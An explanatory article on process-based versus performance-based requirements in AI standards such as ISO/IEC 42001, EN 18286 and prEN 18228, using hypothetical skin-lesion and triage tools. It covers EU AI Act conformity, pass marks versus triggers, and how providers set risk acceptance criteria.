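# Process-based and performance-based requirements in AI standards

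## What is the difference between a process requirement and a performance requirement?

AI standards are technical documents that set out how organisations should build, test and run AI systems. Much of the debate about them concerns process and performance requirements. A process requirement obliges an organisation to carry out, manage or document an activity, such as assessing risks, keeping records or naming someone accountable for the system. A performance requirement sets a measurable result that the product must achieve and lets the maker choose how to achieve it.

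Meeting one kind of requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A company can follow every procedure in a standard and still sell a tool that works badly, and a tool can pass a hard test even if its maker keeps no records. A certificate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which kind of requirement it covers. AI standards have so far consisted mostly of process requirements. This is slightly odd, because trade law has favoured performance requirements for more than forty years, and many regulators have too, at least officially.

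### How a voluntary document comes to bind people

The World Trade Organization's treaty, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved for common and repeated use, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or ways of producing them. Following a standard is voluntary. When a government makes such content compulsory, the treaty calls it a technical regulation.

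Committees write most standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee on AI. Its European counterpart belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two of the standards bodies that the European Union recognises. Many committee members work for companies that will later have to apply the standards. *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, which sets the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) standards policy for federal agencies, states that such a committee should be open to interested parties, prevent any single interest from taking control, allow appeals, and decide by consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

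A voluntary standard can become binding. An agency can copy it into a regulation or cite it in one. A US law of 1995 requires federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of their own, in both rules and purchasing, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A hospital can refuse to buy software that doesn't conform to a standard. Two companies can write a standard into their contract, so that failing to meet it is a breach of contract.

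The European Union has a subtler device, the presumption of conformity. A law states a duty in general terms. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard that fills in the detail, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a maker who follows the standard has met the matching legal duty. A maker may take another route but must show that it satisfies the law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, relies on this device. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so what a maker must do in practice depends a great deal on the standard. If the standard sets a figure, that figure defines the duty in practice, but if it sets out a procedure for choosing one, the maker chooses the figure.

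Checking that a requirement has been met is called conformity assessment, which OMB defines as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It can be as simple as the maker's own declaration, or it can involve laboratory tests, inspection, certification, or an assessment of the maker's management system (the policies, roles, procedures and reviews by which an organisation runs and improves an activity). Accreditation adds a check on the bodies that carry out the assessments. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a guide for people who draft standards, separates the requirements on the "object" of the assessment from the methods for testing it. The object is the product for a performance requirement and usually the organisation for a process requirement, so two certificates held by the same company may cover different things.

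### Means, ends and the space between them

The classification of requirements comes mostly from scholars of regulation, but it also applies to standards. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output. A rule aimed at the acting stage prescribes a technology or a step, and a rule aimed at the output stage prescribes a result. A rule aimed at the planning stage requires the firm to analyse its own hazards and write its own internal rules. Coglianese and Lazer call this last kind management-based regulation, and it is the core of what people who work on standards mean by a process requirement.

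Coglianese (2024), in *Rule Design*, reduces the matter to two distinctions. A rule can command a means or an end, and it can aim at one contributor to a problem (micro) or at the whole problem (macro). The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a 2018 report on hazardous industries, fills the resulting grid with examples:

- Installing a particular type of valve is a micro means.
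- Keeping sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit is a micro end.
- Running a safety management programme is a macro means, because it turns managers' attention to accidents in general and leaves the choice of valve to them.
- Keeping the workplace free from recognised hazards is a macro end, and a duty of that kind works mostly through the threat of penalties after something has gone wrong.

In standards terms, the valve is a design requirement, meaning that a product must have a stated feature or construction. The emission limit is a performance requirement and the safety programme is a process requirement. These terms don't exactly match the National Academies' categories, which put a rule to inspect equipment at fixed intervals in the same cell as the valve, although inspecting is an activity that an organisation carries out. Everyday usage is even less consistent. Some professionals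 say "performance-based regulation" when they mean emission limits, and others when they mean safety management programmes, so anyone told that an AI rule is performance-based still needs to check what it requires people to do.

The difference between the two kinds is also a matter of degree. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), an account of a workshop of US officials and researchers, places design and performance at opposite ends of a spectrum, according to how much freedom the maker has. A railway rule can require that trackside vegetation not become a fire hazard, or that it stay three feet from the track. Both versions state a result, but the three-foot version leaves much less room for dispute and gives the railway less choice. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) quotes a US court that saw little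 difference between a rule that drivers be able to see in the dark and a rule that cars have lights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that infrared might one day do the job more cheaply. Leaving room for such alternatives is more or less the whole case for the looser wording.

Real rules often mix different types of requirement. For example, the US railway regulator requires passenger cars to have a structure that absorbs crash energy, which is a design requirement. It also specifies how much of the impact the structure must absorb in tests, which is a performance requirement.

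### One skin-lesion tool, four requirements

Suppose a doctor photographs a mole and uses software to check the picture for signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If the software finds any, it flags the mole for a closer look. A standard for this software could contain any of the following requirements, in which all the numbers are invented.

| Kind | Requirement | What the auditor looks at | What a pass proves |
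|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The tool highlights the parts of the image that led to each flag. | The screens and the technical documentation | The feature exists. Whether it helps doctors remains open. |
| Performance | On a test set that the maker has never seen, the tool flags at least 95% of melanomas and leaves at least 80% of harmless lesions unflagged. | The test results and how the laboratory obtained them | The tool reached both figures on those images. |
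| Process | The maker identifies how the tool could harm patients, decides which risks to accept, acts on the rest and reviews the analysis every year. | The risk file, minutes of meetings, interviews with staff | The maker did the work and has people assigned to it. |
| Measurement without a pass mark | The maker tests the tool by a stated method and publishes the share of melanomas flagged for each skin type. | The test protocol and the published figures | The figures follow the method, so buyers can compare them. A tool that flags 60% passes as easily as one that flags 99%. |

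The performance requirement looks the simplest but takes the most drafting. Montgomery and colleagues, borrowing from an earlier guide, divide a performance standard into a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. Here the requirement is that the tool catch melanomas, and the main criterion is 95%. The test specifies where the images come from, which skin types they show and who decided which lesions were cancer. Without a prescribed test, a maker could reach 95% by picking easy images. The standard also needs the figure for harmless lesions, because otherwise a tool could pass by flagging every mole. Coglianese warns that firms can meet the letter of performance rules in general while evading their spirit.

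Chance also affects the test result. Suppose the test set contains 200 melanomas and the tool flags 190 of them, or 95%. With a sample that size, the tool's true rate could easily be anywhere from roughly 91% to 97%. The drafters have to decide whether the observed share or the bottom of that range must reach 95%. If the bottom of the range must reach 95%, the tool would need to flag 197 of the 200.

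Two hypothetical makers show how a company can meet one kind of requirement and fail the other. The first lists the ways the tool could hurt patients, consults dermatologists, and decides that flagging 85% of melanomas is good enough because a doctor examines every patient anyway. It writes down its reasoning and reviews it each year, so it passes the process audit, but it misses the performance requirement by ten points. The second maker passes the performance test by licensing a model that flags 97%. It keeps no risk file and has nobody to read complaints, so when a hospital changes its cameras and the tool begins to miss cancers, nobody at the company notices.

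A passed performance test is strong evidence about the narrow thing it measured, though that evidence becomes less reliable over time. Passing a process audit provides some evidence that people are watching for trouble, but only weak evidence about how many cancers the tool misses today. The audit's value also depends heavily on the auditor. According to the National Academies, one drawback of management-based rules is that regulators may lack the expertise to review each firm's own plans. Coglianese also mentions "pencil-whipping", where a firm complies only on paper.

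The measurement requirement's place in the grid of means and ends depends on its purpose, because Coglianese and Lazer classify duties to disclose information that way. If the purpose of publishing results by skin type is to help hospitals choose a tool, better information is itself the goal, and the drafters still have to pick a means of getting it. If the purpose is to make the maker's managers face their own weak results, the duty is an elementary form of management-based regulation. Either way, the maker violates the requirement only by measuring the tool wrongly or failing to publish the result, however badly the tool performs.

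### Pass marks and triggers

People who argue about "thresholds" in AI rules often misunderstand each other because the word can mean either a pass mark or a trigger. A pass mark is the value that a measured property must reach for the product to conform, like the 95% above. A trigger is a value at which further duties begin. For example, a standard might require the maker to commission an outside audit once doctors have used the tool on 10,000 patients. Reaching that number isn't a failure to conform. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead make the same distinction between using performance as the content of a legal command and using it as the trigger for a different tier of rules.

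Chemical safety law shows that a rule can have a precise numerical trigger without containing a performance requirement. Coglianese and Lazer recount that after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where more than 2,000 people died, the US Congress told the workplace safety regulator to list dangerous chemicals and to prescribe management practices for firms that use more than a specified amount of them. The amount is easy to measure, but exceeding it triggers a hazard analysis and a set of procedures, which are process requirements.

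A pass mark set too low allows bad products to be certified, whereas a trigger set too low makes some firms do unnecessary work. A trigger set too high leaves dangerous products without the extra safeguards. Capability thresholds for the most capable AI models are triggers, because they set the level of ability at which specified safeguards are required.

The firm can also set the numbers itself. Food safety rules known as HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points) require each food processor to find the points in its production where it can control a hazard, and to set a limit for each one. The careful maker likewise chose its own 85%. An auditor can check that the maker set this number, gave reasons for it and kept to it, but the requirement is still a process requirement.

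### The old preference for performance

Article 2.8 of the WTO agreement obliges members, "wherever appropriate", to specify technical regulations in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics. A code of good practice annexed to the agreement applies the same rule to standards bodies. The *Multilateral Agreements resulting from the trade negotiations of 1973-1979*, which predate the WTO, contain nearly the same sentence.

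Montgomery and colleagues illustrate the trade argument with an example about cars. A government that wants cleaner cars can limit their emissions, or it can require a specific type of catalytic converter. If domestic carmakers already fit that converter, the converter requirement shuts out a foreign car that is just as clean by other means, while an emission limit lets it in.

Regulators have their own reasons to prefer performance requirements. Such requirements let firms, which know their business better than officials do, look for the cheapest way to achieve a given result. A design rule can lock in a technology, and it guarantees a market for whoever sells the prescribed part. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 accordingly told US agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible, and later administrations kept the order. The *Performance Specification Guide SD-15*,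 written for US defence purchasing, quotes the same preference from OMB's circular on standards.

Policy has favoured performance standards, but Montgomery and colleagues, who also favour them, concede that agencies often choose design standards. They suggest this may be because design standards are easier to check, some statutes call for them, and companies that stand to gain lobby for them. The evidence for preferring performance standards was also thin. In the early 2000s, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for a systematic empirical study comparing them with the alternatives and found none. The preference rested on good economic reasoning and the experience of officials, who also knew its main condition was that someone must be able to measure the result.

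Article 2.8 contrasts performance requirements with design requirements. It does not mention requirements on how a firm manages itself, so a standard built from process requirements does not obviously violate it. But such a standard lacks the feature that attracted trade negotiators to performance requirements, a stated result that products from any country can meet. The best-known AI standards still rely on process requirements, including ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, and EN 18286, on quality management under the AI Act.

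Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend management-based rules for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed limits. They accept that a tool with a narrow, well-defined task could reasonably face a performance test, and they give skin cancer detection as an example of a tool built for one specific purpose. General-purpose models are harder to test because people use them for so many things. But ISO/IEC 42001 applies to makers of skin-lesion tools as well as chatbot developers, so the difficulty of testing chatbots cannot fully explain why the standard relies on process requirements.

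## Why do most AI standards prescribe processes?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a clear example of a standard that prescribes processes. It follows a template that ISO also uses for its standards on quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The template requires an organisation to decide what its management system covers, make its leaders responsible for it, plan for risks, provide staff and money, carry out the plan, review the results and correct what went wrong. An annex lists specific measures against risk, called controls, such as a procedure for recording where data came from. The organisation selects the controls it needs and records its reasons for leaving out the others.

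An auditor visiting the maker of the skin-lesion tool would look for an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, a risk assessment and signs that managers act on it. If the maker had left out a control, the auditor would check its explanation for doing so. The standard doesn't set the share of melanomas the tool must flag.

EN 18286, the European standard on quality management under the AI Act, deals more directly with the product. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) divides it into two layers. (All three work for BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification.) One layer covers the organisation and overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001. The other covers each AI system from conception to retirement. The maker has to write requirements for the system, verify that it meets them, keep technical documentation, monitor the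 system once it is on the market and report serious incidents. This second layer resembles the quality standard for medical devices more than ISO/IEC 42001. It requires the maker to test the system but doesn't set the score the system must reach.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The organisation and how it governs AI | The maker's quality system, with evidence for each AI system in its scope |
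| Whose interests count | Mainly the organisation's own objectives, with some attention to people outside it | The health, safety and fundamental rights of the people affected |
| Freedom to choose | The organisation selects controls and justifies omissions | The clauses follow the duties in Article 17 of the AI Act |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
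| Pass mark for the product | None | None |

### How EN 18286 got into the Official Journal

JTC 21, the European committee on AI, sent a draft of EN 18286 out for public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft failed. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that too few national members voted in favour, and that those who did represented too small a share of Europe's population. The committee also received 1,288 comments and scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to deal with disputed ones.

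CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised text of EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* confirms that the standard was published and calls it the first in support of the Act. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert says it has legal effect from 14 October 2026.

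EN 18286 has a narrow legal effect because it is aimed at Article 17, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. Risk management, under Article 9, has its own draft standard, prEN 18228. JTC 21 is also preparing a separate standard on accuracy and robustness for Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A maker that fully follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption that its tool is accurate enough to sell.

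The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had examined an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and found it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. CEN and CENELEC still circulated it for adoption as a European standard, with no plan to harmonise it under the Act. A company in Europe may end up with certificates for both ISO/IEC 42001 and the standard written for Article 17, though only the latter has legal weight under the Act.

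### "Performance-based" standards

A recital in the European Commission's request for these standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), calls harmonised standards "technology-neutral and performance-based" and says that this helps companies, especially small ones, to compete on equal terms.

EN 18286 is technology-neutral, because a company can run a quality system whatever kind of model it builds, but it is performance-based only in the loose sense that also covers safety management programmes.

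Recitals explain a decision, but its binding content is in the articles and annexes. The annex on what the standards must contain is much less demanding than the recital. It allows "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications of safety and performance requirements, and makes test methods and objectively verifiable criteria compulsory only "where applicable". On accuracy, the standards must require makers to select, declare and reliably measure their own metrics and levels. Metrics for particular kinds of system, measured against "suitably defined levels", are required only "where justified". JTC 21 could satisfy most of this without setting any pass mark. The recital may be stock wording from older product laws, though that is a guess.

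EN 18286 also conflicts with the checklist that the European Commission uses to review finished standards, because it consists largely of requirements on an economic operator. Under the checklist, as the Commission described it to the Ombudsman, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an operator and its competence or resources. The Commission cited the standard anyway, presumably because Article 17 itself places the duty on the operator.

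### Explanations with documents behind them

The simplest explanation for why EN 18286 prescribes processes is that the EU AI Act requires them. Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is a set of processes, so a standard supporting it could hardly have prescribed anything else. Article 9 likewise requires a risk management system, which the standardisation request describes as a continuous process throughout the AI system's life. But only some of the ten topics in the request are processes. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are properties of a product, and a standard could in principle set numerical requirements for them. The explanation also does not apply to ISO/IEC 42001, which was published before the EU adopted the Act and was not written to support any particular law.

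A broader explanation is that one text has to serve every sector. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, made this argument in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief on what the Act's standards should contain. The JRC called for standards that protect individuals, whereas existing international standards tended to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI. It also called for standards that address products as well as organisations, keep up with recent techniques such as generative AI, and are precise enough for someone to verify compliance. Guidance and recommendations alone would not be enough, because a document without requirements cannot support a presumption of conformity.

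On accuracy, however, the brief concedes that standards may not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Instead, they would mainly ensure that the metrics and thresholds the maker chooses are demonstrably appropriate. The sections on human oversight and robustness likewise say that a standard can't list the right measures for every system, so it should state how the maker must choose and test them.

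Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that how much error people can tolerate depends on the harm an error does, the rules of the sector and what society expects. A miss rate that is acceptable in software that moderates online posts would be unacceptable in software that helps to diagnose disease, so a standard could not set a single number that suits both.

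This is a good argument against a single pass mark for every sector, but it doesn't rule out setting several. The standardisation request expressly allows JTC 21 to write specifications for particular sectors and for particular uses of biometric systems, such as identifying people by their faces. The need to cover all sectors explains why a general standard has no pass marks, but it doesn't explain why the committee concentrated on general standards.

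The third documented explanation is that the tests aren't ready. Different laboratories must get similar results when they apply a test to the same product. Bisconti and Galisai list several reasons why this is hard for AI:

- A model can give different outputs to the same input. Engineers can suppress the variation by fixing random seeds and software versions, but then the test no longer resembles the conditions of real use.
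- Many benchmarks reward shallow pattern matching, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in the score.
- Bias and the potential for manipulation depend on context, so a single score says little about them.
- Makers update their models often, and the world that the models work in changes too, so a result from the launch date goes stale. Repeating the full evaluation each time may cost too much.

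These difficulties are less serious for a tool that sorts pictures of moles into two groups. BSI already sells performance testing of AI models, and Naderi and colleagues list published ISO/IEC standards from which BSI takes some of its metrics, including ISO/IEC 4213 on classification and the ISO/IEC 19795 series on biometrics. There are established ways to measure the performance of such narrow tools, but nobody has decided what level of performance is good enough.

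### Explanations that are harder to check

Setting a pass mark involves a value judgement. Requiring a tool to detect 95% of melanomas means accepting that it will miss about one in twenty, and a committee of technical experts that needs broad agreement has a motive to leave that choice to someone else. Procedures are easier to agree on because members can all support a requirement to "define your acceptance criteria" while having different criteria in mind.

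This explanation is plausible, but the documents support only part of it. The JRC reported in 2024 that committees had often found it difficult to agree on new projects and their scope, "testing the limits of decision-making processes". It did not report that anyone had proposed a pass mark and had it rejected. Process requirements don't always make agreement easy either, since EN 18286 consists of them and still failed its first vote and drew more than a thousand comments. A text full of numbers might have done worse, but nobody has tested this. Minutes of the meetings could settle whether members avoided value choices, but CEN and CENELEC's rules require members to keep working documents within the participating bodies.

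The secrecy is itself disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, release minutes and working papers, and make consultants name their clients. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission replied that drafts were different, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied. In her letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that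 the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

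It's hard to tell whether industry's presence explains the preference for processes, because it isn't clear how strong that presence is. The Commission, citing a spring 2025 survey of JTC 21, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. The ETUC newsletter reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered the survey, and warns that the sample may not be representative. The official list of members doesn't give professional affiliations, so outsiders can't check the figures. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a company that pays several engineers to attend every meeting can shape a text more than a volunteer who attends a few.

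Without the minutes, the claim that industry steered the committee towards process requirements is conjecture. The working group responsible for EN 18286 has a convenor from Small Business Standards, an organisation that represents small firms. Even if large companies did dominate, it wouldn't follow that their preferences explain the process requirements. Companies may like a process standard because it lets them choose their own targets, but one with an excellent product might welcome a pass mark that its rivals can't reach, and many would highly value the certainty of a fixed number.

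A better-supported explanation is that a template for process requirements already existed. ISO had a structure for management systems that thousands of companies knew from quality and security audits, and it reused that structure for ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 also reuses existing material. Naderi and colleagues rate its overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as high for scope, leadership, planning, support and review, and conclude that a company with a mature AI management system already has most of the organisational part of EN 18286 in place. Bisconti and Galisai recommend such reuse where possible, so that international companies don't have to follow two conflicting texts.

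Certification bodies also benefit, since their auditors can use existing skills to check a familiar structure. BSI ended its webinar on EN 18286 by advertising its training, pre-certification and certification services. This shows there is a market for such services, but not that the market shaped the standard. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that convenience had limited influence, at least in Europe.

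Deadlines are the remaining possible explanation. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, and by September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The replacement request of 23 June 2025 gave them about ten weeks, until 31 August 2025. They missed that deadline too, adopting EN 18286 more than ten months late. The other standards were further behind. In February 2026, the draft on accuracy and robustness had not yet gone out for public enquiry.

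The EU eventually postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws. The EU Council gave final approval to the amending law in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The recitals of that law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on EUR-Lex, mention the delayed preparation of standards. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would include many medical tools.

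The standards are certainly late, but it is unclear how the delay affected their content. A committee in a hurry will probably use a template and postpone the difficult numerical requirements, which would fit with the quality management standard arriving first. But that standard would also have arrived first if Article 17 were simply the easiest duty to write a standard for. The extra time allows a rough test. If haste was the main obstacle, the later standards should contain more numerical requirements than the early ones. If they don't, the need to cover all sectors and the weakness of the tests become more convincing explanations.

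### General methods, sector numbers

To work within the limits of general standards, Bisconti and Galisai propose a layered model. In this model, horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, define families of test methods, the maker's duties and the form evidence must take. Profiles, which are standards for a sector or a type of use, refer to those methods and add operating conditions and pass marks.

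For the skin-lesion tool, the horizontal standard would specify how to document the test images, measure the tool's errors and report the uncertainty in the result. The maker would repeat the test under controlled changes, such as noisier pictures or different hardware, and report how much the scores vary. Bisconti and Galisai call a result reproducible if the measured property stays stable under such changes, even when individual outputs differ. A laboratory would then no longer need to reproduce every output exactly, which removes one objection to testing AI.

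A profile for clinical use would then add the numbers. It could set a minimum share of cancers that the tool must flag and a minimum share of harmless lesions that it must not flag, both for patient groups in which the disease is common and for those in which it is rare. It could also require the tool's stated confidence to match how often it is right across patient groups. A profile for railways could use the same basic tests with different values. Laboratories would reuse their equipment and skills, while people who know each sector would decide what counts as safe there.

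The model has practical drawbacks. A maker needs evidence for both layers, and assessors need to understand both. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a digital technology authority and, say, a medical products authority could each assume the other is checking a particular safeguard.

The layered model also differs from the JRC brief in having the sector's standard set the accuracy threshold, which the maker must then reach. Under the brief, the maker chooses the threshold and must show that it is appropriate. Only the layered model would have stopped the careful but overconfident maker from settling on 85%.

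This approach works only if someone writes the profiles. The JTC 21 drafts that ETUC's newsletter described in February 2026 covered topics such as bias and logging, or techniques such as language processing. None was a profile for a sector such as health care or transport. Unless other rules for the sector set a figure, the maker of the skin-lesion tool still has to choose one.

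## Who decides how much risk is acceptable under an AI risk management standard?

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is a draft European standard that national standards bodies have been reviewing since May 2026. According to its scope, it requires a provider to set objective criteria for the risks it will accept, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Under the AI Act, a provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. That company therefore decides, at least initially, how much risk is acceptable.

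The draft calls these rules "risk acceptability criteria", and many people call them "risk acceptance criteria". A criterion can be a numerical limit, such as at most 1 error per 1,000 patients, or a condition stated in words.

### Risk to the company or risk to the patient

Standards use "risk" in two senses. ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts that guide to AI, uses the same definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for committees that draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, follows Guide 51, as do prEN 18228 and the AI Act.

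Suppose a hospital uses an AI triage tool, which sorts arriving emergency patients by urgency, and the tool sends a man with a heart attack to the waiting room. Under Guide 51, the risk is the likelihood and severity of harm to him. Under ISO 31000, the tool's maker starts from its own objectives. It might lose the hospital's contract or have to pay damages, but if the man dies and nobody traces his death to the tool, those objectives might not be affected at all. A decent company will include patient safety in its objectives, and the two definitions then lead to much the same analysis. But Guide 51 counts a patient's injury as harm even if the company chooses not to make patient safety an objective.

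The Commission gave this difference as one reason for finding ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. ETUC had already reported in September 2024 that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC, including one on risk. prEN 18228 excludes risks to organisations themselves from its scope, and its drafters confined ISO 31000 to a one-page annex. They also adapted Guide 51's definition of harm, adding interference with fundamental rights and keeping damage to property or the environment only where it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

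### The procedure, step by step

For a company that sells a triage tool, the draft's procedure would work roughly as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. **Policy.** The draft lists a policy for establishing the criteria among management's responsibilities. The managers might decide, for instance, that any criterion for a life-threatening error must rest on a comparison with experienced nurses.
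2. **Acceptance criteria.** Clause 4.4 contains general requirements, a process for establishing and updating the criteria for residual risk (the risk that remains after protective measures), and a separate process for the overall residual risk. The company writes down that the tool may wrongly send at most 1 patient in 1,000 to the waiting room.
3. **Risk estimation.** The company starts from the tool's intended purpose and from misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a hurried nurse skipping the blood pressure reading. It lists what could go wrong and estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. If a test on 5,000 past patients turns up 15 misses, the estimate is 3 in 1,000.
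4. **Risk control.** Three is more than one, so the company has to act. The draft sets out a hierarchy of controls, which in product safety normally means a safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. The company retrains the model and adds an alarm for chest pain.
5. **Residual risk.** The company estimates the risk again and compares it with the criterion. It also checks that it has dealt with every risk on its list.
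6. **Overall residual risk.** Five different kinds of error might each affect 0.8 patients in 1,000 and so pass a limit of 1. If they rarely strike the same patient, together they affect about 4 in 1,000, and the company has to judge whether that total is acceptable.

After the launch the company collects information from hospitals and acts on what it learns.

Two annexes cover how the provider arrives at its criteria. Annex C is on fundamental rights, and Annex D, about a page long, is on objective evidence for the criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. "Objective" in the scope therefore seems to mean that an outsider can check the evidence behind a criterion and whether the product meets it, rather than that a correct number exists. Both annexes are informative, meaning that they give guidance but impose no requirements,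 so an auditor can't fail a provider just for ignoring them.

This approach is also used outside AI. The scope of ISO 14971, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), has almost the same sentence about acceptable levels, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". ISO 14971 narrows the manufacturer's choice a little, because top management must have a policy that bases the criteria on applicable regulations and relevant standards, and takes into account the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected.

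JTC 21 seems to have settled on this sentence late. In February 2026, ETUC described a draft that would set out methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk, and added that a revised scope was awaiting approval. By May, the scope no longer mentioned such methods and contained the wording used for medical devices. The committee may have backed away from specifying methods, or it may just have borrowed familiar wording. The drafting group's minutes would help to show which, but they are confidential.

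Greece closed its comment period on 30 June 2026, and the German deadline was 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the page for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. No result of the vote appears to have been published by early December. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which an AI standard that passes its enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18228 takes that route, objections to clause 4.4 won't change the first edition.

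### What Article 9 adds

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who makes that judgment. The Act makes the provider responsible for complying with Article 9, so the provider judges first.

The same paragraph also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", to mitigate what it can't eliminate, and to give the hospital information and, where appropriate, training. These duties don't depend on the provider's criterion, so a company whose tool already meets its own limit may still have to adopt a feasible improvement. Read literally, though, the duty to reduce risk has no stopping point. A triage tool can always miss fewer emergencies by sending more people to the front of the queue, until everyone is at the front and the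 tool is useless. Somebody therefore still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. This is useful because a provider that sees its test results first can choose thresholds those results already meet.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Triage software will often also count as a medical device, though, and device law usually requires an outside body to be involved. National market surveillance authorities can later order measures against a system that presents a risk, even if it complies with every rule. They will generally do so only after noticing a problem.

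prEN 18228 has no legal effect yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the quality management standard was still the only harmonised standard published for the Act. If the Commission eventually cites prEN 18228 for Article 9, the presumption of conformity will extend to that article, and the provider's own criterion for acceptable risk will carry considerable legal weight.

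### Ways to defend a number

Engineers have several established methods for justifying an acceptance criterion, mostly from workplace safety and railways. To illustrate them, suppose hospitals use a tool on 100,000 patients a year, and it wrongly sends 2 in every 1,000 to the waiting room, or 200 a year. If one in 50 of those 200 patients dies but would have survived with prompt care, the tool's errors lead to four preventable deaths a year.

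**As low as reasonably practicable**, or ALARP, comes from British safety law. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second check by a nurse costs €2 per patient and halves the misses. If that comes to €200,000 a year and prevents two deaths, the cost is €100,000 per death prevented. British officials value preventing a death at well over a million pounds when appraising road schemes, so the company could hardly call the check disproportionate. Under ALARP, a company must keep improving safety until further improvement costs far too much, rather than stop at a fixed limit. This depends on honest cost estimates. The role of cost is also more doubtful in European law. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 warned manufacturers that device law left no room for economic considerations when reducing risks, and the AI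 Act's phrase "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost either.

French railway engineers use a simpler rule, that a new system must be **no worse overall than the existing one**. The tool would pass in a hospital where nurses working without it miss 4 patients in 1,000, but fail in one where they miss only 1. The rule suits triage because a good comparison is available, although somebody still has to choose the hospital. "Overall" also allows trade-offs, so a tool that catches more heart attacks could pass even if it misses more cases of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection.

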